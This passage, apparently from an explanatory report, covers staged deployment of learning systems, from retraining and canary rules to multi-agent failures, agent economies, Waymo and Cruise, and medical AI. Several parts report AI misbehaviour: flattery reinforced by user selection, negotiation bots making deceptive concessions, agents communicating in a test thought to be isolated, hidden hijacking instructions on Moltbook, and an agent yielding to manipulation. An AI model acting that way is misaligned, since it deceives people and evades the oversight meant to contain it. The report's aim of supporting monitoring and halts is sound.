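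$$\mathbb E\bigl[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. If the reward is 1 for answers that people keep and 0 for the rest, the rejected answers drop out of the formula. What remains is ordinary training on the answers that people kept. Users and websites thus set a reward that no developer wrote down, and it may work against the model's safety training.

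Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to personal questions are flattering, and users post flattering answers twice as often as frank ones. Two thirds of the posted answers are then flattering. If each new model trains on the posted answers and reproduces their mix, the share rises to four fifths, then eight ninths, and reaches 97% after five generations. Real models also train on much other text, so any such effect would be slower.

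The experiment makes the mechanism credible but does not measure how strong it is in practice. The checking program was always right, whereas users make mistakes. The researchers also tested each generation on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so part of the gain may come from practice on those tasks. In runs of up to ten generations, they saw no clear sign of *model collapse*, the loss of variety and quality that can follow when models train on their own output. They leave open whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.

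### A framework with three responses

Many systems retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, a November 2026 study, describes a framework that adds two other responses and rules for when to use each.

It allows retraining only if three gates are open at the same time:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels. The window begins where the drift seems to have started and holds up to 2,700 cases.
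- The incumbent has become less accurate by a set amount, five percentage points in the main experiments. The comparison period ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift, because detectors react late and the cases just before that point may already be affected.

If the detector fires but labels are scarce or the loss of accuracy is small, the system alerts a person, keeps the current model in service and monitors it more closely. It can retrain later if enough labels arrive while the alarm is still on.

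A retrained model has to pass two canary stages. It serves 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, then all cases until another 600 have labels, while the system records what the incumbent would have predicted. The decision to promote it uses only the cases that exactly one of the two models got right. If the challenger alone was right $n_c$ times and the incumbent alone $n_i$ times, the system requires

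$$z=\frac{n_c-n_i}{\sqrt{n_c+n_i}}\ge 1$$

The challenger takes over at 60 cases against 45, where $z$ is about 1.46, but not at 55 against 50, where $z$ is about 0.49. If the two models were equally good, the test would still promote the challenger about 16% of the time. With 600 cases, it can reliably detect only improvements of about 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, so it would usually reject a refund model that was half a point better.

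The system's response after a rollback depends on the cause. If the challenger did clearly worse than the incumbent, or worse than always guessing the most common answer, the system enters a *soft hold* and does not retrain for 1,500 cases. It can retrain sooner if accuracy collapses while labels are available and the data look sound. If the input data are corrupted, for instance because a sensor is stuck at one value, the system enters a *hard hold* and cannot retrain early under any circumstances. The hard hold ends when 200 cases in a row look clean, or after 5,000 cases at the latest. The check for corruption needs no labels, so it can work before the labels needed to measure accuracy arrive.

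All this takes time. Let $\tau$ be the delay before labels arrive, counted in cases, and $L_D$ the time until the detector fires. One full cycle of adaptation then takes about

$$L\approx\max(L_D,\ \tau+0.7\times2{,}700)+\left(\tau+\frac{300}{0.2}\right)+(\tau+600)$$

cases. The study used a delay of 800. If detection is quick, this gives 2,690 + 2,300 + 1,400 = 6,390 cases.

In each cycle, the system waits for labels three times, once before retraining and once in each of the two canary stages. If the refund shop has to wait two weeks for true outcomes, one cycle takes at least six weeks. Having clerks grade a sample on the same day would save far more time than speeding up training.

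### Mixed results on 13 data streams

The study tested the framework on eight public data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors, and on five streams with artificial drift or corruption. Each policy earned one point for each correct prediction and lost points for every retraining, alert and rollback. The framework did not beat simpler policies in every case, contrary to expectation.

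When retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, a simple policy had the highest average score on every stream, sometimes tied. That policy was either retraining every 2,700 cases or retraining at every alarm. The framework beat the alarm-triggered policy on only three streams. It did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat both simple policies and the policy of never retraining over some range of costs. On one of these streams, the range was 237 to 961 wrong predictions per retraining. Below such a range it was better to retrain more freely, and above it not to retrain. If a mistake costs the refund shop $20 and retraining costs $2,000, the ratio is 100, which would fall inside the range for only one of the four streams.

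The framework avoided unnecessary retraining. Before the disturbance began on the five artificially disturbed streams, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy. But its rollbacks did not protect it as well as expected. On a stream with subtle corruption, it ended up about 25,800 points behind the alarm-triggered policy, out of some 539,000 cases.

Using two kinds of hold made no clear difference to the score on the stream meant to test them. The researchers then built another stream with a burst of corruption shortly before real drift. A single fixed hold was still blocking retraining in all 30 runs when the drift arrived, whereas the hard hold had already ended because the data were clean again. Accuracy was 67% with the two kinds of hold and 62% with the fixed one. The study presents this only as proof that the design can help, because the researchers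 chose the timing to make it matter.

The most awkward finding for advocates of staging is that the canary usually lowered the score when retraining required few resources. Removing it from the framework raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the other. Adding a canary to the alarm-triggered policy also lowered the score on 11. After real drift, the incumbent is often the faulty version, and testing its replacement keeps it in service longer. The canary also rejected many challengers that would have helped.

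This is good evidence that a canary has a downside, which can be large when the world changes quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The score deducted one point for every mistake, so a slightly late refund counted the same as a leak of bank details. The framework can roll back only during a canary, so removing the canary removed rollback too. The 30 runs on each stream differed only in which cases went to the challenger, so they are not 30 independent tests of how often retraining goes badly wrong.

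On a stream of forest data, using a canary lost about 14,200 points over 61 retrainings, or around 235 per retraining. By this rough estimate, a canary would be worthwhile if one retrained model in a hundred would otherwise do as much harm as 23,500 ordinary mistakes. That much harm is hard to imagine from a model that labels types of forest, but easy to imagine from an agent with access to customers' bank accounts. However, adding a canary to the alarm-triggered policy reduced the largest temporary drop in accuracy on only six streams, so the study offers little evidence that canaries prevent ordinary drops.

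### When to freeze

A workable freeze rule looks for specific reasons to distrust further learning. The refund shop could use these four:

| Reason to freeze | How the shop can check | When to resume |
|---|---|---|
| No gain on held-out tasks | compare the newest model with a fixed older one on requests that clerks decided and training never used | when drift makes the frozen model worse |
| A guardrail metric gets worse | compare wrongful refusals and complaints with those of the same older version | after finding the cause and testing a fix |
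| Corrupted data or feedback | look for missing fields, frozen values and sudden changes in the share of discarded examples | after a long enough run of clean data |
| Updates slower than drift | compare the length of a full update cycle with the time between major changes | when faster labels or a shorter test close the gap |

The refund shop should be patient in applying the rule about gains. In Corrêa and colleagues' blocks puzzle, the third, fourth and fifth generations solved about 149, 142 and 154 tasks. Freezing the model after one disappointing update would have ended training at the fourth generation and missed the best one. The shop also needs enough graded cases. By the rule of thumb from Microsoft's rollouts, detecting a change of half a percentage point takes about 12,500 requests, or 25 days' work at 500 a day. The shop can therefore judge gains about once a month, even if it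 retrains every night. If it checks more often, it should use a sequential test.

Guardrails and data checks have to work faster when a system keeps learning from its deployment. Training should stop as soon as corrupted data is detected, before anyone knows whether accuracy has suffered, because a pause does little harm and a model trained on bad data may be hard to repair. Feedback should be checked as carefully as inputs. Tracking how many examples the training process discarded would probably have exposed Composer's broken tool calls early.

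The evidence for the rule about drift is suggestive. Retrain-Alert-Rollback identified three streams on which its cycle was short enough to finish between changes, and its framework beat the alarm-triggered policy on two of them. On four streams the cycle was too long, and the framework lost on three, with no clear difference on the fourth. With a different kind of model, one of the two wins became a loss. On a stream whose pattern reversed every 2,253 cases, the framework did slightly worse than never retraining, but the alarm-triggered policy, which skipped the canary, did better than both. If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, shortening the cycle may therefore be better than freezing the model. Otherwise, the shop should stop automatic retraining and let clerks handle the new kinds of claim.

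Freezing a model can make it far less accurate if the data keep changing. On one stream of insect data that changed continually, a model that never retrained was right about 17% of the time, compared with 54% for one that retrained on a schedule. A frozen refund model therefore still needs monitoring and a regular sample of decisions made by clerks. If a guardrail metric has been getting worse for two weeks, the current model has already learned from those two weeks, so the shop should go back to the last version from before the decline, freeze it, and set aside the data collected since.

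## What changes when learning agents communicate with each other?

The software that the refund model deals with can change even while the model is frozen. Suppose customers start filing claims through AI assistants, and the shop splits its own agent into three. One agent reads the claim, another checks the parcel's status with the carrier, and the third decides whether to grant the refund and pays it. Each agent passed its own tests, but they can still fail when they interact.

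One reason is that messages spread errors. If each of the shop's agents is right 98% of the time, and a mistake by any of them makes the decision wrong, the team gets about 94% of requests right. It makes nearly 12,000 mistakes a day, compared with 4,000 for the single model.

Agents also adapt to each other. A customer's assistant may learn that the shop quickly pays claims for parcels left with a neighbour, and start mentioning neighbours more often. The refund model retrains on those claims, and the assistant adjusts again. Results from testing the two together soon go out of date because both have changed.

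Finally, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Among $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs:

| Agents | Pairs | Time to test each pair for one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 83 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,325 hours |

If every pair among 1,000 agents has been tested together, updating one agent makes 999 of those tests out of date. Faults that appear only when three agents interact are even harder to find, since 1,000 agents form about 166 million groups of three. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds, because such failures take time to emerge and spread.

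### The negotiation experiment of 2017

An early experiment at Facebook shows how feedback can change the way agents communicate. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained chatbots to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each bot, but they valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with reinforcement learning. Each bot's reward was the points it got from the deal, or zero if the two did not agree. The bots got no reward for using normal English, an omission that researcher Dhruv Batra acknowledged, according to WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017).

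When both bots learned by practising with each other, their messages drifted away from human language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Such shorthand still works if the only listener is learning it at the same time.

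To limit the drift, the researchers let only one bot learn from rewards and kept its partner fixed at the version that imitated people. They also made one update on the human negotiations after every four updates from rewards. They tracked the drift with *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts human messages. It rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

Keeping the bots' messages in English did not preserve the words' usual meanings. Some bots asked for an item that was worthless to them so they could give it up later as a concession. One version opened messages with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, perhaps because people in the training data rarely kept negotiating after such an opening.

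Practising with a fixed partner also made the bots look better than they were. The bot trained on rewards beat its fixed partner 7.1 points to 4.2, and they reached a deal 90% of the time. Against people, it lost 4.3 to 5.0 and reached a deal only 67% of the time. People often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn bot, and the bot had not learned to expect this from practising with its fixed partner.

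Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the bots' private shorthand was useless for that, so they changed the training and continued the research. There was no emergency, and the bots were not part of any Facebook product. But newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear after they invented a language. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" because it confused changing an experiment's parameters with unplugging an AI.

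### How teams of language models fail

Most agents in today's teams are language models whose weights stay fixed while they work, so this kind of drift does not explain their failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures in 1,642 records from seven popular agent systems into 14 kinds. The systems failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as agents that repeated steps or did not know when to stop. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one guessed instead of asking for clarification. The remaining 24% came from missing or faulty checks of the result.

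In trials of possible remedies, clearer roles raised task success by 9.4 percentage points and an added check raised it by 15.6. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats are enough, because an agent can follow the format and still leave out information its partner needs.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) support that doubt in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages in more than 29,000 runs. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure. About a fifth of the failures they could fully trace produced no immediate warning, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. Such a message can still have a valid format. For example, the shop's paying agent might receive a report that is missing the carrier's note "returned to sender".

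The team's layout mattered more than its model. Under these faults, a flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. The flat team did better mainly because the evidence could reach the last agent by another path. Switching to the flat layout fixed 19 to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another language model fixed less than 5%. The researchers caused the faults themselves, so these figures measure how much damage a fault does but not how often one occurs.

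Agents can also receive every message and still agree on a wrong answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates between agents built on open models. The agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of them, but this is true almost by definition when a debate ends with a wrong answer. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of these, 91.2% also contained an error, but agents agreed too early in only 20% of them, compared with 71% of the failed debates.

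Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and agents with the correct answer lost to a mistaken majority more often. Letting agents look up documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts.

Whether a team of agents beats a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and layout with equal computing budgets. Agents under a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Agents working independently did 70% worse than a single agent at a planning task in which each step depends on the one before. The average effect across tasks was close to zero. In *CooperBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code together,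 success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These models are no longer the best available, but Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. A coordinator can catch wrong answers, but Zhou and colleagues found in their hierarchies that a coordinator helps little when the evidence never reaches it. The error factor did not significantly predict performance after Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, so it would be a poor basis for a halt rule.

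Another option is to check messages as they pass between agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in a team's discussion and found that it could grow into a false consensus. A program that traced where each claim came from kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the refund shop, the paying agent could require a link to the carrier's record before accepting "the parcel is lost".

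### From one partner to an open network

The shop could introduce communication in five stages, adding one source of uncertainty at a time:

| Stage | What to measure | When to halt growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners: one agent learns, the others stay frozen | task success with the partner and with people; drift from human language | success with people falls while success with the partner rises |
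| Recorded messages, including damaged and hostile ones | share of bad messages the agent acts on without a warning | the share exceeds a limit based on the harm these messages could do |
| Closed population: all agents respond, and some learn | message volume, shared errors, how well people can follow the messages | messages multiply, or people can no longer predict what they will lead to |
| Limited links to outside agents with known owners | the same measures, separately for inside and outside agents | a measure leaves the range seen in harmless closed runs |
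| Open network | the same measures on random samples, plus harm reports | harm spreads faster than staff can trace it |

Recorded messages are realistic, but the sender cannot react to the agent's reply, so the shop needs a closed population before it lets its agents deal with real assistants. Doubling that population from 100 agents to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, so engineers setting a gate should measure the size of a step by the pairs it adds. If several agents learn, the engineers should update one at a time so that they know which update caused a change.

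*Task success* should measure the team's final result, because a customer can get the wrong refund even when every agent does its own part well.

To monitor *message volume*, the shop can track the average number of further messages that each message triggers. If the average is 0.9, a burst of 100 messages dies out after about 1,000 messages in total, but if it is 1.1, the burst grows to about 670 messages per round after 20 rounds and keeps growing. The shop should stop adding agents well before the average reaches 1.

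*Correlated errors* matter most when one agent checks another. If the deciding agent and its checker are each wrong on 2% of requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 80 of the shop's 200,000 daily requests. If they use the same model, they might both be wrong on 1%, or 2,000 requests. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built on a single model more often failed to recover, which may be because their agents shared blind spots. The shop can measure the overlap by having clerks grade both agents' decisions on the same sample of requests.

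To measure *intelligibility*, clerks could read a sample of messages and predict what the receiving agent will do. Checking for English words isn't enough, as the bots that said "Deal" showed. If the clerks' accuracy fell from 95% to 80% in a month, the shop should stop expanding the deployment, even if task success had improved. It should also test the agents with an unfamiliar partner, which would reveal conventions that only the old partners understand.

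A population is closed only if the testers know all its communication channels. In July 2026, agents exchanged messages during a test in which OpenAI believed they were isolated. Tests should therefore cover communication channels. Engineers should list every place where one agent can write and another can read, such as shared files, logs and web pages. They can then plant a unique phrase in each place and see which agents repeat it.

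When a measure crosses its limit, the shop should stop adding agents and links, freeze learning and return to the last population size that worked. Removing the newest agents is not enough if the others have stored their messages. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one compromised agent can spread its fault through shared knowledge, and that selection within a population can override the safety of individual agents. For example, if the shop keeps copying the refund agent that gets the fewest complaints, it may soon have a population of agents that pay every claim.

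### Sandboxed agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of a closed population to whole markets. They describe a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Its *permeability* is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless people design something else. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many attribute to automated trading, as a warning of how quickly trouble could spread. In riskier sectors, agents might first have to pass tests in a sealed market.

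Experiments in closed markets have exposed problems that a test of one agent would miss. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), competing sellers drove prices down in a destructive spiral. In a second market, one dishonest seller used many identities to flood buyers with deceptive offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that models differed in how easily other agents could manipulate them, and that gaps in their performance widened as the market became more complex.

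A fully sealed market is useless for real trade, however, because its value comes from affecting the outside world. Every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this the "leakage problem". They suggest starting with narrow, controllable uses and adding *circuit breakers*, automatic rules that slow or stop trading. A breaker might respond to a jump in transactions, or to one group of agents taking over a resource. It could begin by limiting the fastest agents and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity until somebody identifies the problem.

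The proposal lists what could trigger a breaker but gives no thresholds. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would give agents more economic authority as they pass harder tests, but it acknowledges that its thresholds still need calibration and that it has no complete answer to agents that form coalitions. Repeated simulations of a closed market could supply initial thresholds, though real traders may behave less predictably than simulated ones.

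*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) is more sceptical of sandboxes. It argues that their interfaces can leak data, that sandboxes for single agents do not scale, and that an agent can break any limit on its role that exists only in its prompt. It cites an agent that would have passed a short test, since it resisted 12 consecutive attempts at manipulation before giving in to sustained emotional pressure. These objections are a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, for example with a payment system that refuses any refund above $500 without a clerk's approval. They are a weaker argument against sandboxes, since agents that leak data from a sandbox would probably leak more without one.

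Agents from different owners add conflicts of interest. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can make the group's results worse, and that groups that form on their own may have no leader to settle disputes. A customer's assistant works to get the refund paid, whether or not the claim is honest. The shop should therefore treat outside messages as claims to verify, never as instructions, at the stage of limited links.

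Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, shows that an open network adds security risks. Some of its agents appeared to ask for private channels, which revived the fears of 2017. Kahn argues that these agents were probably imitating science fiction and human forum posts, since their models were no longer learning. The more serious risk was that many agents had access to their owners' computers. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents, and a security firm found an unsecured database that exposed 1.5 million access keys.

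In an open network, the shop can disconnect its own agents but not anyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about permeability, which no single participant controls because it depends on many people's choices. A halt rule for the whole network would need an operator with the authority to pause it, so the participants have to agree on that operator before they open the links.

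## How has staging worked for driverless cars, medical AI and building control?

On public roads, unlike on open networks of agents, an authority can already order a halt. California decides when a company may run cars without drivers and can send the company back to an earlier stage. Hospitals and cooling plants also introduce learning systems in stages, but they collect evidence at very different speeds.

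### California's permit stages

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 miles for each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe.

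The test miles have to cover the car's *operational design domain*, the places and conditions the company designed it for. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to extend this domain needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

These distances are too short to measure safety. By the benchmark the taxi company Waymo uses, human drivers in its areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car twice as dangerous would still have a 47% chance of completing both testing stages, 100,000 miles in all, without an injury crash. The mileage rule keeps out companies that have hardly tested, but the judgment of whether the cars are safe depends on the safety case. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the rules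 don't define this term.

Before a company can charge for driverless rides in California, a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, reviews how it will protect passengers. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how slow this step can be. The commission approved paid driverless service in San Francisco in August 2023, parts of Los Angeles in March 2024 and San José in May 2025. The DMV approved a much larger area in November 2025, but the commission did not do so until August 2026. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and said stalled cars had blocked transit in San Francisco during a power cut. Commission staff rejected the protest because road safety is the DMV's responsibility and local control should be addressed in broader policymaking.

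Few companies get far through these stages. According to the California State Assembly, 36 have a permit to test with a driver and six have received one to test without a driver.

### Waymo's evidence

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities. Its software first drives in simulation. Waymo then enters new places through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It usually offers driverless rides to employees before opening a city to the public.

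Each new version of Waymo's software has to meet the company's internal approval guidelines. One standard is a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the danger, which is more demanding than a comparison with an average driver. Waymo stresses that it uses its published crash statistics to check approval decisions afterwards, not to decide whether a version is safe enough to release.

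Those statistics cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo compares them with police-reported crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most:

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

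The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its 95% confidence intervals, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for the long-run average over that distance, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The range for all injury crashes is narrower, about 79% to 85%, because there were far more of them.

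The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

The injury benchmark is adjusted upward because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, which is a more important limitation, and the mileage comes from only five areas, none with much snow. The total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but it combines many software versions, so a fault in the newest one would barely change the average.

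### How fixes reached the fleet

One such fault concerned school buses, which drivers must not pass while the bus has its red lights flashing. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then concluded that they were in a school bus's way and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, gives the sequence:

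- In mid-September, Waymo deployed the release broadly.
- On September 22, monitoring picked up what Waymo later identified as the first case.
- On October 30, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule.
- Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed the fix in steps on all 3,067 affected vehicles.

Waymo took eight weeks from the first case to the last update. Installing a fix in steps guards against a faulty fix but leaves some cars with the old fault for longer. Koopman and Wagner had warned that it would be impractical for any developer to repeat a full road-testing campaign before every update, so developers have to use monitoring to catch some of the faults that testing misses.

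The fault caused no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five more incidents in November and wanted the cars to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The two sides were applying different standards, since cars that pass school buses illegally less often than human drivers do are still breaking the law.

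A year later, it was still unclear whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating the fix because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

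When Waymo has no fix for a fault, it can limit the conditions in which its cars drive. On April 20, 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo used weather controls and map changes that day to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads at risk of flooding. Returning to an older version would not have helped, because the recall covered software going back to 2022.

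### The freeway ban

Waymo tried the same approach on freeways. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. Some cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo kept its cars off freeways until they had new software.

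The fix did not solve the problem. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car apparently tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. From November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo also restricted freeway driving in other markets. Later that month, it filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, while still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes.

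The halt worked quite well. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, so the state acted on a warning sign before there was an accident. The state also removed only the part of Waymo's authority that had caused trouble. The rules adopted in April had given the DMV explicit power to limit an operator's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. The advance rule worked less well, because the cars had returned to freeways with an unreliable fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

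### What Cruise did not report

The state had reacted much more severely to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day but did not mention the dragging. The DMV later said it had seen video only up to the first stop. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that the staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had left the officials to notice the dragging for themselves. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

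On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still let the company test with safety drivers, which amounted to a return to the first stage. To regain the permits, Cruise had to meet the requirements "to the department's satisfaction" (techyes, *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety*, 2023). It never regained them, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

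Engineers could correct the car's error. The incomplete report was worse for the permit system, because a regulator that cannot trust a company's account of one crash cannot rely on its safety case either. California now requires companies to report system failures, stalled cars and hard braking as well as collisions, so one omission is less likely to hide a problem.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Texas, which had no comparable permit stages at the time. In June 2025 it started carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began removing the employee from some cars. In California, where it had a permit only for testing with a driver, it offered rides with a person at the wheel. Zoox, an Amazon company whose cars have no steering wheel, opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco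 two months later. In early 2026, neither company had a long enough driverless record for a comparison like Waymo's.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals call their form of shadow mode a *silent trial*. Researchers record a model's predictions about current patients without showing clinicians, and later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. They measured how often it gave a higher score to an infant with a blockage than to one without. The figure was 90% in development but fell to 50%, no better than chance, in the silent trial, where the predictions did not affect any child's treatment. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected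 for these differences, the figure was 85 to 91% on two further sets of patients.

Many hospitals used Epic's sepsis model although no such check had been published. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, had reported 76 to 83% on the measure that Kwong and colleagues used. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 63% across 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At a typical setting, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A silent trial would have let a hospital find this out before its staff had to respond to thousands of false alarms.

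A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will use the predictions well, because it hides the predictions from them. The next stage is limited use, ideally as a randomised trial. Sweden's MASAI trial assigned over 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the high-risk ones had two readers.

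The researchers had set a safety limit in advance, which required screening with AI to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After about 80,000 women had been screened, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. In the full trial results, reported in 2025, the rates were 6.4 in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused harm. So in 2026 the MASAI researchers reported cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the system narrowly passed. Getting this result took years. The trial is good evidence for wider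 use in similar screening programmes, but a clinic with different scanners or patients would still be wise to begin with a silent trial.

### Approving updates in advance

A medical device company that improves its model after approval must normally go back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any significant change. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

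For example, a company might plan to use recordings from new hospitals to retrain a model that detects irregular heartbeats. The plan could require that, on a separate set of recordings, the new version catch at least as many cases as the old one and give no more than 1% extra false alarms. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release any version that passes. It needs a new application to make the model detect a different disease, because the plan can't change what the device is for.

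Under this plan, the FDA makes its judgement at the start, and later gates can then rely on numbers. The plan suits a company that retrains often, but it depends on the quality of its test, which should also include the kinds of patient on whom a new version is most likely to fail.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Cooling is much easier to stage because its results appear within minutes. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, used neural networks to recommend settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. At one site this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, but it gave the operators a lot of extra work.

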